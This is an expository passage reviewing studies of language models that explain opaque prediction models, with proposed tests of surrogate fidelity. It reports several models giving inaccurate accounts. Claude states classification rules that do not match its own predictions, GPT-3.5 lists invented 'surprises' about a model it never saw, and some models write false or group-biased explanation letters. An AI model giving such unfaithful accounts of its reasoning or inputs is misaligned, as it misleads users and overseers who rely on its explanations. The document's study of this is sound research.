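In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) looked for errors of this kind in letters about unfavourable decisions on loans, promotions, remedial classes and law-school places. Five language models wrote the letters from each person's details and the SHAP values of the three most important features. Particular feature values led the models to make plausible but false statements. Some of those values are more common in one social group than another, so the errors affected the groups unequally.

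Another part of the experiment better isolates the language model's beliefs. The prediction models had no access to attributes such as sex and race, and the prompt included this fact. Van den Bulck and colleagues disclosed the attribute to the language model, withheld it, or swapped it for another value, keeping everything else fixed. When they disclosed it, the language models gave less explanation to some groups, or described them more negatively. These were groups that have faced discrimination or that people stereotypically associate with worse outcomes. Because the attribute played no part in the prediction, the difference must have come from the language model, and withholding the attribute mostly removed it. The unequal errors disappeared with a more faithful language model, which suggests that false statements, at least, will become rarer as models improve.

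A program can catch some of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the finished text. A program compares these with the original SHAP table, and the writer receives corrections for any mismatches, such as an instruction to change a positive influence to a negative one. But the table contains no reasons, so this comparison can't check a reason that the letter adds, such as that a long loan is risky "because your job may not last".

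Results for clinical text look better. In *NEURON* (2026), accounts that drew on retrieved text covered 94% of the total SHAP attribution over 30 runs. They scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP values alone. However, coverage appears to count whether an account mentions the important features, and an account can mention a feature but get the direction of its effect wrong.

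TalkToEBM avoids approximate attributions by giving a language model the exact curves of an additive model, one at a time, as lists of numbers. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues had GPT-4 read a model that predicts death from pneumonia and list anything surprising. GPT-4 pointed out that one curve included negative albumin levels, which are impossible, and that the risk fell when creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, rose above about 5. It suggested that there might be few such patients or that they receive more intensive care. Both ideas are worth investigating, but they came from medical knowledge, not the curve.

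GPT-4 also called it surprising that the risk fell as blood pressure rose, because high blood pressure usually indicates severe health risks. But very low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients with pneumonia, as Lengerich and colleagues mention in another context, so a doctor would expect at least part of that curve. GPT-4 described the curve correctly but judged it by the general risks of high blood pressure rather than the danger of low blood pressure in these patients.

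When Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same kind of question without giving it any model, it listed five surprises and rated how surprising each one was. One was that smokers had a lower death rate than other patients. This account came entirely from GPT-3.5's prior beliefs. GPT-4 replied that it couldn't see any graphs and offered general advice instead.

Language models can also misdescribe their own predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 twenty small tasks with two input features, in which the classes formed patterns such as spirals or checkerboards. It had no tools. For each task it saw 60 labelled points, labelled new ones and stated the rule it had used. Garnelo and Czarnecki then drew the boundary that the stated rule implies:

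- In 6 tasks, both the predictions and the rule fitted the true pattern.
- In 4 tasks, the predictions largely fitted but the rule implied a different boundary.
- In 10 tasks, neither fitted.

The four tasks in the middle are the clearest failures of explanation, because the rule would be a poor surrogate for predicting Claude's answers. In the last ten, the rule and the predictions might be wrong in the same way, so 6 out of 20 isn't a fidelity rate. The comparison was also made by eye. These tasks had no subject matter, so a language model can evidently produce a plausible rule that differs from its behaviour even when beliefs about medicine or lending play no part.

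Readers may not notice when a letter doesn't match its table, so their approval is poor evidence that it does. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which treats written accounts of SHAP values as prompting trust more than helping decisions, cites earlier experiments in which explanations made people accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations without improving the combined performance of person and system. It also cites experiments in which people found empty explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

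### Why the same knowledge helps prediction

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues show how useful a language model's beliefs can be when the aim is to predict real outcomes. Their method, LoID, gives a language model sentences such as "The impact of missed payments on default is" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. With P⁺ and P⁻ for these probabilities and T for a set of differently worded sentences, the expected weight of feature j is

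$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \ln\frac{P_i^{+}}{P_i^{-}}$$

If "positive" is three times as likely as "negative", μ is ln 3, or about 1.1. The spread across the different wordings, σ, measures how uncertain the belief is. A Bayesian regression then starts from these beliefs and adjusts them to the data.

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues trained models on data that left out parts of the population, such as certain age ranges, and tested them on the whole population. LoID improved predictions on 13 of 15 datasets and recovered an average of 42% of the performance lost to the unrepresentative data. This makes sense because the language model learned from what people have written about things like missed payments, which partly reflects the same world that produced the outcomes, so it supplies evidence about the people the training data left out.

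The same calculation can go wrong when the target is f. Suppose the language model expects a weight of 1.1 with σ = 0.3. A small sample suggests a weight of −0.5, with a standard error of 0.6. Weighting each figure by one over its squared uncertainty gives

$$\frac{1.1/0.3^2 + (-0.5)/0.6^2}{1/0.3^2 + 1/0.6^2} = 0.78$$

If the sample consists of real loans, 0.78 is probably a better estimate than −0.5, because a small sample can easily get the sign wrong. But if the sample consists of f's yes-or-no answers, and f rewards missed payments because of the coding error, then −0.5 was right. The language model's belief about the world is still correct, but it doesn't describe f.

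The resulting surrogate resembles surrogate S in the ten-case example, which predicted outcomes better than f but explained f worse. In most places, f learned something true about the world, so prior knowledge makes the surrogate more faithful and more accurate, but it makes the surrogate misleading where f is wrong. A method can therefore gain average fidelity from prior knowledge while becoming less likely to reveal a flaw in f.

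More queries reduce the problem. With 100 times as many answers from f, the standard error would fall to 0.06 and the combined weight would be −0.44, close to f's actual behavior. This works only if the language model, or the program it uses, takes proper account of the new evidence, and if the queries cover the feature.

### Testing a surrogate for prior knowledge

One test compares the fidelity of two surrogates that the language model builds with the same access to f, one using the real column names and the other using codes. A difference shows that the names mattered, but not whether they helped or misled the language model. Codes don't remove every clue, since a column of numbers from 18 to 90 still looks like age. Swapping names between columns reveals more. The swap doesn't change f's calculations, so the surrogate should be the same as before once the names are translated back. If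 the weight for "income" follows the word to its new column, that weight came from the language model.

**Reversing a known effect** tests whether the surrogate follows f or the language model's beliefs. The language model produces one surrogate for f and another for a copy of f in which a familiar risk factor has the opposite effect. Suppose the weight of missed payments is 0.8 in f and −0.8 in the copy, but 0.8 and −0.1 in the two surrogates. The surrogate's weight moved by 0.9 instead of 1.6, so it captured only 56% of the change. Reversals of several sizes are worth trying, because a strong belief can more easily override a small reversal.

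**One check is to use a model with no effect.** The simplest is a copy of f that ignores income. Any weight the surrogate gives income must then come from the language model or from correlated features. In a study of simulated patients, Liu and Yang counted a false alarm if the surrogate had an effect of 0.5 or more where a relationship was usually planted. They also counted effects of that size at 65 other locations where the simulated data contained none. The second count needs careful interpretation, because the network itself may have learned noise at those locations.

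Rezaei and Krishnan shuffled the protein yields among the mixtures to remove all effects. Eight of ten formulas still passed their filter, but most of these were nearly constant, and the remaining two cancelled each other out. R² rose by only 0.019, which was indistinguishable from zero. They then told the language model that it could decline if it found no structure. It declined in four of five runs on the shuffled data and in none on the real data. Such an instruction is easy to add and seems worth including in any prompt for a surrogate.

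It also helps to know whether the language model was trained on the dataset. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every row of one class from the prompt, then asked the model to label those rows. For example, the prompt might contain only benign tumours and the test only malignant ones. A method that learns only from the prompt scores zero, because the label "malignant" never appears there. Claude labelled the hidden rows almost perfectly for breast cancer and irises, and did well on two other datasets. Garnelo and Czarnecki attribute this to memorisation. General knowledge about tumours might also contribute, but in either case the labels didn't come from the prompt.

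**Compare with a prior-only surrogate.** Have the same language model write a surrogate p from the feature names alone, in a separate session without data or queries. Then look at the inputs on which p and f disagree. On these inputs, following f and following the language model's beliefs lead to different answers. The fidelity of g on this disagreement set D is

$$\text{fidelity on } D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x) = f(x)\big], \qquad D = \{x : p(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

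Suppose we test 1,000 inputs with yes-or-no outputs (all numbers invented):

| | f and p agree | f and p disagree | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| g matches f | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Fidelity of g | 99% | 40% | 90% |
| Fidelity of p | 100% | 0% | 85% |

The surrogate g has a fidelity of 90% to the opaque model f, but p, the language model's own prediction, reaches 85% without any information about f's behaviour. On the 150 inputs where p and f differ, g matches f on only 60 (40%) and, since there are two possible answers, matches p on the other 90. Over all 1,000 inputs, g agrees with p on 930 and with f on 900, so it is closer to the language model's beliefs than to the model it is supposed to explain.

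The 40% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The user can easily reduce this by having f and p label as many made-up inputs as the budget allows and keeping the ones on which they disagree. If the outputs are numbers, (g − p)/(f − p) measures how far g has moved from p towards f. For example, when p gives log-odds of 1.0, f gives −1.0 and g gives 0.2, the result is 0.4.

A low figure may be due to the language model's prior knowledge, or f's odd behaviour may be too complicated for a short surrogate. Fitting an ordinary tree of similar size to f's outputs, without a language model, can help separate the two explanations. If that tree matches f on 105 of the 150 inputs, a better surrogate was available and the language model failed to produce it. If the tree also matches only about 60, the size limit is the more likely cause.

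The choice of p also matters. The trees that the four language models wrote from feature names alone differed greatly in quality, so it is safer to write several versions of p and report the result for each. The stroke study compared Astra's surrogates with an analyst's but not with a prior-only surrogate, so we can't tell from Astra's high R² how well it would have done without queries.

### Unexpected effects that a language model did report

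The stroke study is still the best evidence that a language model can report effects that contradict its expectations. Liu and Yang drew the reversed effects from a list of ten factors whose influence on stroke patients is well established, including age, drowsiness and unconsciousness. Astra surely had firm beliefs about most of these factors, but it reported every planted reversal except the smallest.

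In the earlier calculation's terms, Astra had almost no uncertainty about the data, because its calculator returned exact log-odds. With coded names, it could have described a reversed effect just as well, but it couldn't have called the effect a flaw. The simulated patients also suggest that Astra could describe effects without relying on prior beliefs, since it recovered planted relationships among laboratory values that it could have no beliefs about.

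The one missed reversal fits the idea that a language model falls back on its beliefs when an effect is small, but small effects are harder to find regardless of beliefs. Astra more often reported reversals that weren't in the model, and these made up over half of its checkable reports that a factor worked in the wrong direction. GPT-3.5 made a more extreme version of this error when it listed surprises in a model it had never seen. Asking a language model for contradictions makes it less likely to overlook one, but probably also more likely to report one that doesn't exist.

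So prior knowledge seems to do little damage when a language model can measure effects exactly and is told to look for surprises. In practice, often neither condition holds. A commercial service may return only a category, and a bank employee who asks for a plain summary of f doesn't tell the language model to look for surprises. Liu and Yang's reversed models would be a good way to test what happens when the prompt asks only for a summary.
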